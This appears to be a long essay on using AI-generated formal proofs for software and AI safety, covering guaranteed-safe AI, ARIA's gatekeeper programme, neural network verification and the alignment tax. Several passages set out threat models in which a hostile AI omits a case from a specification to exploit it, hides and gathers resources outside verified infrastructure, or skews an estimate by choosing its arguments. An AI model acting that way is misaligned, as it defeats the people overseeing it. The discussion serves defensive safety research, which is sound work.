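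Some tasks no longer need a person during the proof. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) reports that an AI system produced a verified interpreter for RISC-V programs in 30 minutes, in 1,859 lines of Rocq, with no human help. On the SFBench benchmark, the company Theorem used AI to translate 1,276 problems from Rocq to Lean and to prove each translation equivalent to its original. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* gives the company's estimate that the work would have taken 2.7 person-years by hand, or about half a day per problem.

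Translation suits automation unusually well because the original text determines what the theorem should state. Theorem's *lf-lean* explains that a program generates each translation's specification from the Rocq source. Most software has no original to compare it with.

Work on liblzma, a widely used compression library in which an attacker hid a backdoor in 2024, was much less automatic. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 theorems about functions in its decoder, and `lzma_decode` alone took 1,595 agent sessions. People kept control of the models and specifications and approved each revision. The theorems are about C source code and assume that some of the functions it calls behave as described.

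It is cheaper to prove theorems about a copy of the program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents rewrite functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, line by line in Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about the copy. By November, a second agent had reviewed and accepted 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of the total, and the work had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory. However, the copy is linked to the real program by tests, so if the tests missed a difference, the real function could be wrong even though the proof is correct.

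In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus of the verification company Runtime Verification argue that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. The xv6 and Signal projects fit this pattern, since people spent their time deciding what to prove and how to describe the machine. The table therefore understates the remaining cost where someone else had already written the specification, as with the fuzz tests.

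| Work | Old cost | New cost | Can the figures be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel | seL4: 20 person-years; 23 lines of proof per line of C | xv6: 102 days, two researchers; 240 lines of proof per line of source | Labour, roughly. Proof length, no: the xv6 proof covers compiled code, and the theorems differ |
| cJSON, 391 lines of C | At seL4's rate: about 200 person-days and 9,000 lines of proof | About 630,000 lines of proof; a few weeks for all 239 entry points | No. The new theorem only rules out crashes, and the old figure is an extrapolation |
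| Formalizing mathematics | 40 hours per textbook page | Classification of finite simple groups: 24 days for about 15,000 pages | No. The new figure is elapsed time for dozens of agents, and people also directed them |
| Move borrow checker | Five to six months (estimate) | 27 working days; 39,000 lines | Partly. Nobody did the work the old way |
| Category Labs' Rocq proof | Four person-weeks | Under one person-week (forecast) | Partly. It is the same proof, but the new figure is a forecast |
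| Translating 1,276 Rocq problems into Lean | 2.7 person-years (estimate) | AI translated and proved them | No. The old figure is the company's estimate of human labour, with no matching figure for the AI |

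## Specifications and world models for AI safety proofs

The machine descriptions in the xv6 and Signal proofs could draw on processor makers' published accounts of what each instruction does. A theorem that an AI system is safe to run in a hospital, on a road or in a power station must also describe the place, but nobody publishes a comparable account of such places.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides the task of showing that an AI system is safe into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. Other people can check this evidence, which can be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

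Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it could establish that a controller never sends an "open" command when its gauge shows a nearly full tank, but not that the tank never overflows, because that also depends on how the gauge, valve and water behave.

The paper ranks the approaches to each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

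| Part | A low level | A high level | What cheaper proof changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 4: a model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics | Little, except for the proofs at level 4 |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: rules in ordinary language, which an AI interprets | 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Nothing directly |
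| Verifier (0 to 10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 9: a reliable limit on the probability of failure, including formal proof | A great deal |

In 2024 the verifier was a serious obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that AI could take over much of the specialized proof work, as it now has. Their level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read, which rules out millions of lines of Rocq. But they consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the checker.

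Writing a specification is routine for a drone that must stay inside a set area, but much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A designer could choose something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a system that optimizes for few complaints may find ways to prevent them without preventing harm. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because many different goals usually fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data.

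It sometimes helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts. For example, nobody has a good formal definition of correctly recognizing a pedestrian, but it's much easier to define what it means for a car not to hit one.

### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research argued in *Provably safe systems* that even a hostile AI could safely supply the proofs. The AI would have to submit a proof that each design it produces meets the specification. If a design violates the specification, no valid proof exists, however intelligent the AI is, so the checker rejects whatever it submits. If the checker accepts the proof, people can use the design without knowing the AI's motives.

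The argument requires that checking a proof be reliable and take little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof language that takes about 300 lines of Python, but the false Collatz disproof shows that widely used kernels can have exploitable bugs. The argument also requires that the AI not write the checker, though it may write the code and the proof. People must keep control of the specification, but AI can help them make sure it is complete.

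Something also has to enforce the proof requirement, or the AI's owner could run it without proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro want computer chips, drones and DNA synthesizers to refuse any program or action that lacks a proof. Secure hardware would check the proofs and erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. Finally, the argument holds only if people can describe the relevant physical and social systems precisely enough to prove things about them.

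Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AI. They argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. The argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from his incompleteness theorems, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.

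Inferring danger from the lack of a safety proof works for a machine with finitely many states and a complete description, because in principle someone could check every state. The inference is weaker for physical systems, whose descriptions may be incomplete. If the axioms don't mention how fast a valve closes, they have a model in which the tank overflows, so safety can't be proved from them, even though the actual valve may be fast enough to prevent an overflow.

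### A theorem about a water tank

Suppose an AI decides when to fill a 1,000-litre tank. A small program sits between the AI and the valve and passes on an "open" command only if the tank holds 990 litres or less. The following Lean theorem measures time in whole seconds and water in whole litres.

```lean
theorem never_overflows
    (level : Nat → Nat) (valveOpen : Nat → Prop)
    (start  : level 0 ≤ 1000)
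    (rule   : ∀ t, valveOpen t → level t ≤ 990)
    (opened : ∀ t, valveOpen t → level (t+1) ≤ level t + 10)
    (shut   : ∀ t, ¬ valveOpen t → level (t+1) ≤ level t) :
    ∀ t, level t ≤ 1000 := by
  intro t
  induction t with
  | zero => exact start
  | succ t ih =>
    by_cases h : valveOpen t
    · have a := rule t h
      have b := opened t h
      omega
    · have c := shut t h
      omega
```

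`level t` is the amount of water after t seconds, and `valveOpen t` means the program orders the valve open during the next second. The last line of the statement, `∀ t, level t ≤ 1000`, is the specification.

The assumption `rule` describes the small program. The other three make up the world model, in which the tank starts with at most 1,000 litres, an open valve adds at most 10 litres per second, and a shut valve adds none. The tank may also lose water, since the assumptions about the flow set only upper limits.

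The proof is by induction on time. If the valve is open, the tank held at most 990 litres and gains at most 10. If it is shut, the level doesn't rise. The Lean command `omega` does the whole-number arithmetic.

The AI doesn't appear in the theorem, so the theorem holds whatever the AI requests. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that in their framework, a guarantee about a system's outputs doesn't require understanding how the system works.

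Now suppose that the real valve takes three seconds to close. The tank contains 990 litres, the AI asks for more water, and a second later the level reaches 1,000. The program orders the valve shut, but another 30 litres come in and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but it assumes `shut`, which is false for this valve, so checking the proof with more kernels wouldn't help.

The specification is also incomplete, because a tank that stays empty forever satisfies the theorem. If the tank supplies cooling water to a machine, an empty tank may be more dangerous than a full one.

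Once an engineer notices the slow valve, automated proving simplifies the repair. The program's limit has to drop from 990 to 960 litres, since 960 + 10 + 30 is 1,000. The new proof has to keep track of the last few seconds, which is tedious for a person but easy for a prover. A prover can also show that the theorem fails without the hypothesis `shut`, so the engineer knows that the valve needs testing, but somebody still has to test it.

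A monitor can do part of this while the plant is running. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend software that checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switches to a backup if they don't. If the AI closed the valve at 500 litres and the level kept rising, a monitor could detect the fault long before the tank was full.

A world model may also be wrong only some of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower limit is about 92 percent for a day and practically zero for a year. The real system might do far better. Still, the early hope was that proof would stop risk from accumulating over many self-modifications,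 and here it accumulates through the world model instead.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of both papers, and Omohundro answered at length. Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs wouldn't make the landing system fail. Their proofs didn't show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one analysis software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk.

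Omohundro replied that engineers already use equations, tables of material properties and design rules to build bridges that stand for centuries. If someone writes those rules in Lean, an AI can prove that its bridge follows them, and anyone can check the proof without trusting the designer. Another critic pointed out that the rules work because bridge builders want their bridges to stay up, and that a designer who wanted a collapse could probably follow every rule and still cause one. Omohundro agreed that today's practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and took this as a reason to model the adversary formally too.

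Dickson also thought that the most serious threats were too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone might have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro proposed a much narrower proof. A DNA synthesizer could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a regulator, and the proof would only have to show that nobody can make the machine skip this check. This seems a good approach for DNA synthesizers because it leaves the difficult biological judgement to the people who sign, just as some laboratories already leave it to an approval committee.

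Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the complexity objection differently, arguing that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model accurate enough for an attacker to find one plan that works may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every plan. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

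Data is a further difficulty, because even a perfect simulator needs to know the starting conditions. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Responding to a related worry, Omohundro argued that proofs don't always require simulation. Conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a spring can swing at any future time, without anyone calculating its path. The tank theorem is similar, since it needs only an upper limit on the starting level. It is much less clear whether such shortcuts exist for a brain or a society, and Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail.

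Omohundro called Dickson's objection about timing the biggest challenge. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would soon help with models of physics or biology. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026. That forecast came true, but it concerned proofs, where the two already agreed that AI would help.

Dickson's last objection was that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a back door, and users of an online chatbot can't inspect it. Omohundro recommends tamper-resistant hardware and verifiable manufacturing records, which would help, but their sensors and records would then have to be trusted too. This check is easier for software, because a user can confirm that the file on a computer is exactly the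 one the theorem describes.

Another critic imagined a program that sends a database server a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. Proving the program harmless would require a model of every server it might contact. A different commenter asked whether Omohundro thought anyone could prove that a system like the human brain would always do something safe. Omohundro answered that the aim was to make infrastructure safe against AI attacks. That narrower aim also avoids the database problem, because people would prove that the server withstands every possible request and wouldn't need to prove anything about the program sending them.

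This makes the problem much more manageable, because the server's code is available and its specification is comparatively easy to write. But it protects only what people have verified. Omohundro conceded that an AI hiding and gathering resources outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put the three-part framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act in a business or a power grid only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

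The programme was still following that plan in April 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams would develop quantitative safety guarantees for safety-critical uses of AI.

That November, ARIA cancelled an £18 million contract for specialized machine learning just before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that the judges would probably have chosen no winner, because ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for modelling and proof.

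The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper is of limited use if people can get the same AI without one. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, his co-author on the 2024 paper, took over as director.

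In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in 2027. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for further teams in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* requires each team to state its assumptions about attackers, work in eight-week cycles and submit its verified system to a separate team that tries to break it.

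ARIA has therefore arrived at much the same position as Omohundro, with proofs about the systems an AI might attack instead of proofs about the AI's effects on the world. Trying to break the verified systems is a sensible addition because it can expose false assumptions that a proof checker would not detect.

Earlier projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end. In one of them, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain before building mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. The interviews gave the team knowledge that a theorem prover could not have supplied.

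### Whether AI can write the specification

Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. ARIA's tools are meant to help people and AI write these together, and to find edge cases and hidden assumptions that a reviewer might miss. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, which advertised £14.2 million for this work and the underlying software, mentions AI assistants that write and review world models and safety specifications. These are goals, and the revised plan doesn't report how well such assistants work.

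Elsewhere, AI already writes some specifications, as in Google DeepMind's work on Signal and the translation of traffic rules into logic. In both cases people had a good idea of what they wanted before the AI began. Cryptographers had defined forward secrecy long before DeepMind's project, and legislators had written the traffic rules.

AI may help most where people don't yet know exactly what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that AI could criticize a proposed specification or find cases where two candidates disagree. For a water tank, one candidate might require at most 1,000 litres and another between 200 and 1,000. An AI could point out that only the first allows an empty tank, and an engineer who knows what the water is for could quickly choose between them.

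This kind of help is fairly safe even if the AI is unreliable, because the engineer can judge each example. Letting the AI write the whole specification is riskier. The argument for accepting proofs from an untrusted AI depends on a checker that rejects bad ones, and no comparable program rejects bad specifications. A hostile AI could leave out the one case it planned to exploit and then supply a valid proof. Ammann's plan assumes that AI can speed up formal methods without anyone trusting it blindly, but lists as an open question how much help people can get from AI that isn't reliably aligned.

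## Proofs about trained neural networks

The water-tank theorem does not involve the AI, but other safety questions are about the AI itself, such as whether a slight change in lighting could make a driving system misread a stop sign. Answering such a question with a proof requires proving something about a trained neural network.

The program that runs a network is short. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights and adds up the results. Many networks then replace every negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The network's behavior depends almost entirely on its weights, which may number in the millions or billions.

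The main difference from ordinary code is that training sets a network's weights through many small adjustments, so no programmer chose them. In the C loop that skips spaces, the invariant `i ≤ n` holds because the programmer designed the loop around it. A network's weights contain no readable design of this kind.

When a network has no design for a proof to follow, the obvious proof is to run it on every possible input. If the input is an image made of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, there are more than 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible images. A prover could instead check every combination of which ReLUs output zero, but a network with only 300 ReLUs has about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

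### Bounds for nearby inputs

Programs called neural network verifiers usually prove a narrower kind of theorem, known as local robustness. It covers one input, such as a particular photograph x, and every input close to it.

```
For every image x' in which each number differs from x by at most ε,
the network gives x' the same label as x.
```

The main technique, bound propagation, starts with a range of inputs, such as −1 to 1 for a tiny network with one input x. It then computes a range for each value inside the network, layer by layer, until it has a range for the output, instead of testing nearby inputs one by one.

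```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b
```

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so their ranges alone show only that y is at most 2. This bound is loose because a and b can't both be large. Better verifiers track how each value depends on the input. Here a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2, so y is at most 1, which proves the claim.

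In larger networks these sloping bounds lose precision too. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and computes tighter bounds for each. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the verifier runs out of time on hard problems.

An annual competition tests verifiers, programs that try to prove theorems about neural networks. The largest network in the 2025 and 2026 editions was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 18 theorems about it cover changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528. In 2026 the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18.

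That makes VGGNet-16 slightly larger than GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, but size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition also has a benchmark of two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. They have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, and the benchmark's designers simplified them to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 theorems, with 100 seconds for each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark would rarely expose a wrong answer because its designers had removed most cases with counterexamples. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers.

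A verifier's answer is weaker evidence than a proof that Lean's kernel has accepted. The competition doesn't require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a theorem holds, though its organizers name this as a long-term goal. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques can't certify the code that runs, and offers test problems that include the rounding. The largest networks in these problems have about 170,000 weights.

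Training for robustness also lowers accuracy. One 2026 benchmark used networks trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A network trained for changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale labelled 83.5 percent of the test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it robust to such changes on 66.0 percent. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

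Even a perfect score would not prove that the labels are right, and it would cover only the neighbourhoods of the chosen photographs. For text, it's hard even to define a neighbourhood. The competition's sentence benchmark turns each sentence into 30 numbers and draws a box around the numbers for its paraphrases. The best tools settled all 1,080 theorems, 662 of them by finding counterexamples, but a point in the box needn't correspond to any sentence a person could write.

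### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

A network's average accuracy over all inputs is more useful to know than its behaviour around a few of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove lower bounds on average accuracy without running the network on every input. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned.

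"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 very small transformers, each trained from a different random start to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on a network's weights never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is the calculation itself, carried out on one network. The length of the proof is measured by the amount of arithmetic in the second part.

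The networks use a simple procedure based on attention, the transformer component that sets how much each position contributes to the output. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 200,000 times as much as 40. The networks then copy whatever they attend to.

Brute force must check 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 16,777,216 sequences, but the network's mechanism makes it possible to check fewer. In the sequence 7, 20, 50, 31, the network's margin for 50 over any wrong answer is a sum of contributions from the four positions, weighted by attention. A mixture of 7 and 20 in the first three places can't reduce this margin more than the worse of the two would alone. To cover this sequence, it's enough to check sequences that end in 31 and whose first three numbers are 50s and copies of one smaller number.

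Here is the count for a largest number M. If the last number is also M, the first three places can hold no smaller number (1 case) or one, two or three copies of any of the M smaller numbers (3M cases). If the last number is one of the M smaller ones, at least one M must come earlier, so there are 1 + 2M cases for each. The total is

```
1 + 3M + M(1 + 2M) = 2M² + 4M + 1
```

Adding this up for M from 0 to 63 gives 178,816 cases, about 1 percent of the original number. The proof doesn't need a separate case for each order of the first three numbers, because it assumes the least favourable order.

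Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention rises steeply with a number's size. They put all sufficiently small third numbers into one group and assume the worst case for that group. If the proof can't show that the network gets the whole group right, it counts every sequence in the group as wrong. This leaves about 6,300 groups, one for each combination of largest number, last number and number of copies.

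| Proof | Cases or groups | Estimated arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 16,777,216 | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| One smaller number at a time | 178,816 | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Small numbers in groups | About 6,300 | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The arithmetic falls much faster than the number of cases because the shorter proofs also calculate the main matrix products once and reuse them.

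Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and consistently found that shorter proofs gave looser guarantees. Some of the shortest guaranteed an accuracy close to zero. Better understanding of a network allowed a tighter guarantee at the same proof length, and guarantees were generally tighter for networks whose attention more closely matched the simple description of it. The parts of the calculation that the researchers couldn't shorten were also the parts they understood least.

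The biggest obstacle was what the paper calls structureless noise. The simple description of attention is slightly off in each of several matrices. These errors mostly don't reinforce one another in the real network, but a proof that doesn't multiply the matrices out has to allow for the possibility that they do. Even for a one-layer network, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude too large to give a useful guarantee.

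The follow-up *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that, in later work on networks that had learned group operations, a more detailed explanation tightened the guarantee without lengthening the proof. But people had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. The paper suggests automating this with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to describe the activity in many layers with one list of features. A general method then turns any crosscoder into a proof by bounding its error one layer at a time.

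```
error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error
```

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the total error after 12 layers is about 41, roughly 4,000 times the error of a single layer. In experiments on small story-writing models, the method gave meaningful limits for individual layers of one kind but none for a whole model.

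### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed giving up proof for this purpose. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians guess at things they can't prove. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N. Accounting for the known relations between the two events raises this estimate by about 30 percent. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but the estimate gives a good reason to expect it.

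The general rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. This can give badly wrong estimates. For example, treating the primality of x and x + 1 as independent gives an estimate of infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes. Accounting for the fact that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even reduces the estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3.

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this kind of reasoning into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. The estimator would take a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and would always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no answer until it receives a valid proof. Unlike a logical inductor, which learns from a stream of proofs, it would weigh the particular arguments it receives.

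Their argument against insisting on proof is that a proof must rule out every coincidence, even those nobody has reason to expect. Suppose a network's output contains 100 small errors, each equal to plus or minus 0.01. A proof that uses no other information about them must allow for a total error of 1. If the errors are independent, the total is usually around 0.1. There may be no short proof that the errors mostly cancel, because they cancel for no particular reason. Gross and colleagues suspected that the noise in neural networks is often like this, and suggested heuristic arguments as one way around the problem.

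For safety, though, coincidences may be what matters. A model might do something dangerous only when two internal signals are both active, each of which is active on one in a thousand inputs. If we presume the signals are independent, the estimated risk is one in a million. But if some hidden phrase activates both, the true risk may be a thousand times higher, and the estimate won't change until somebody finds the phrase.

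Heuristic arguments are also riskier than proofs to accept from an untrusted AI. More arguments can't make a true theorem false, but Christiano and colleagues expect that a valid heuristic argument will sometimes make an estimate worse, so an AI that chose which arguments to present might be able to skew the estimate. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as estimating a sum by adding the estimates of its parts and staying consistent with anything that has been proved, but in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six.

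### Whether stronger provers would help

AI has already made verifiers much easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months. It proved 1,947 theorems on the main track, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties for wrong answers. But Vibecheck combines mostly known techniques, performed close to the existing frontier, and didn't extend verification to a new class of network.

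A stronger prover can find a short proof that people have missed, but only if one exists. In the experiments on picking the largest number, the short proofs depended on knowing that the network attends to large numbers and copies them. Once the researchers knew this, a good prover could probably have handled much of the remaining work, including the choice among 102 strategies. Without that knowledge, the prover would have needed something close to brute force.

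For language models, nobody yet has explanations accurate enough to base proofs on. Researchers usually interpret these models through stand-in networks whose features people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how much such features change when a sentence is reworded. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. In the worst layer of one GPT-2 stand-in, the features common to both lists made up 27 percent of the features on either. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the figure was 5 percent. In their example, a sentence about culturing a pathogen produced features about workplace culture after a small change, so a safety reviewer who relied on the features would have let it through.

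Ladner and Althoff then used verifiers to prove an upper limit on how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates. Retraining one stand-in to make it easier to verify lowered that limit by about 90 percent. Even so, they could prove survival under rewording for only two or three of its top 20 features. This is partly because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word after 21 percent of the single-synonym changes. They had to treat each layer separately because the verifiers can't yet handle the full model.

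Other attempts to certify explanations are similarly limited. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find parts of a network that provably behave like the whole across a range of inputs, but its experiments are on vision models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reaches GPT-2's second layer, where it certified 47.9 percent of its findings about attention for changes of size 0.001, compared with 0.2 percent for a standard bound-propagation method.

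More capable AI could still help by looking for the explanations. Compact proofs could give interpretability an automatic training signal, as Lean does for theorem provers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a test for explanations from any source, since a better explanation gives a tighter guarantee or a shorter calculation. The AI that proposes an explanation wouldn't have to be trustworthy, because a bad explanation makes the guarantee weaker but never false. The search could still fail if most of what a network does beyond its main mechanism is structureless noise, because even the best explanation would then leave a worst case too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

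## The objection that proof-based safety cannot compete

Suppose researchers found a way to prove something useful about a large trained network. A company would still have to choose the proved system over a rival's cheaper or more capable one. According to the competitiveness objection, most companies wouldn't, because AI built to be provably safe would cost too much or do too little to take the place of other AI. The objection has three premises:

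1. Proofs cost too much labour.
2. Systems simple enough to prove things about are weaker than systems that learn.
3. Nobody can write the theorem that matters, so a company that pays for a proof doesn't get the safety it wanted.

Each premise would be a serious problem by itself, and making proofs easier to produce directly affects only the labour. The answer also depends on whether the proof is about the code around an AI system (such as its operating system and access controls), code that an AI writes, or the AI's own learned behaviour.

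### Who makes the argument

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2022 proposal to replace proofs with heuristic estimates, made a general form of the argument that applies to every method of aligning AI, meaning making it try to do what people want. Christiano argued that a developer can't unilaterally use an alignment method that makes its AI uncompetitive, so avoiding trouble would take global coordination. Christiano's 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment* discusses the "alignment tax", which is what developers give up by insisting on aligned systems. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* describes Christiano's two ways of dealing with it. People can get developers to accept the tax, for instance by persuading them or helping them coordinate, or they can reduce it by making AI easier to align, which proofs would do if they were easy to produce.

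The premise about labour comes from people who verify software. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post on the site of Dafny, a programming language built for verification, notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, take eight times as many lines as the compiler. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says that manual proof, more than any limit of the theory, keeps verified software out of everyday engineering.

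Advocates of proof have given the clearest statement of the premise about weakness. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in *Provably safe systems* that the provable systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which look far too messy to verify. They want AI to train networks, extract what the networks have learned, and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. In their view, networks are powerful because they can learn, so once training is over, other kinds of program could run just as efficiently.

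The blog Bayesian Investor replied in 2023 that neural networks routinely beat everything else at learning. Training a network means running it before anyone has proved it safe, which seems to break the rule that powerful hardware should run only proved software. If the rule applied to training, people could no longer test an unsafe network to find out why its proof had failed.

Much of the premise about the missing theorem comes from MIRI's 2013 caution about mathematical proof. MIRI pointed out that Rabin's formal requirement left out an attack, and that his proof assumes factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" digital signature scheme, and two years later Hwang and colleagues broke it. The four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

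A proof assistant would very probably have caught that error, but people still have to decide what to require. MIRI thought "friendliness", its word for an AI being good for humanity, would be much harder to specify than security because it depends on philosophy. Its staff therefore tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly".

MIRI argued that an AI that people prove correct might work, and that one without a proof definitely won't. It didn't conclude that proof was uncompetitive. Anyone who believes that an AI without a proof definitely won't work has no easier alternative to proof. Most developers evidently don't believe this, so the competitive disadvantage of requiring a proof matters to them.

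### What proof costs in 2026

Several projects from 2026 measured what verified software costs to produce. One of them, *Vero* (2026), tests whether AI agents can build whole repositories of verified code. The best setup, GPT-5.5 at very high reasoning effort, cost $106 per completed repository when it wrote both the code and the proofs. Other setups cost between $182 and $464. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from the default roughly tripled spending but produced 13.5 times as many completed repositories.

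The weakest agents cost the least per specification, about 50 cents, because they proved only the easy ones. That low cost is misleading if the unproved part contains the bug. Agents that didn't finish also cost more than those that did, because they spent the rest of their budget on theorems they never proved.

On smaller programs, *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average of 62 cents and 28 minutes to write and check a specification. It compares this with five months of manual work on a real parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, though the parser was probably much harder than the average test program. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that considers cost when choosing which specialist agent to call for each piece of a proof. The system cut costs by up to 30.9 percent compared with the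 strongest alternative.

None of these prices includes much human labour, and none says how the cost of a proof compares with the cost of the software. The alignment tax is a comparison of that kind, so a small model helps:

```
extra cost = (people's work on the proof + computing) / cost of the unproved system
```

The seL4 kernel is the example here for the years before 2023. Its proof took 20 person-years, and a similar kernel without a proof would have taken four to six, assumed here to be five.

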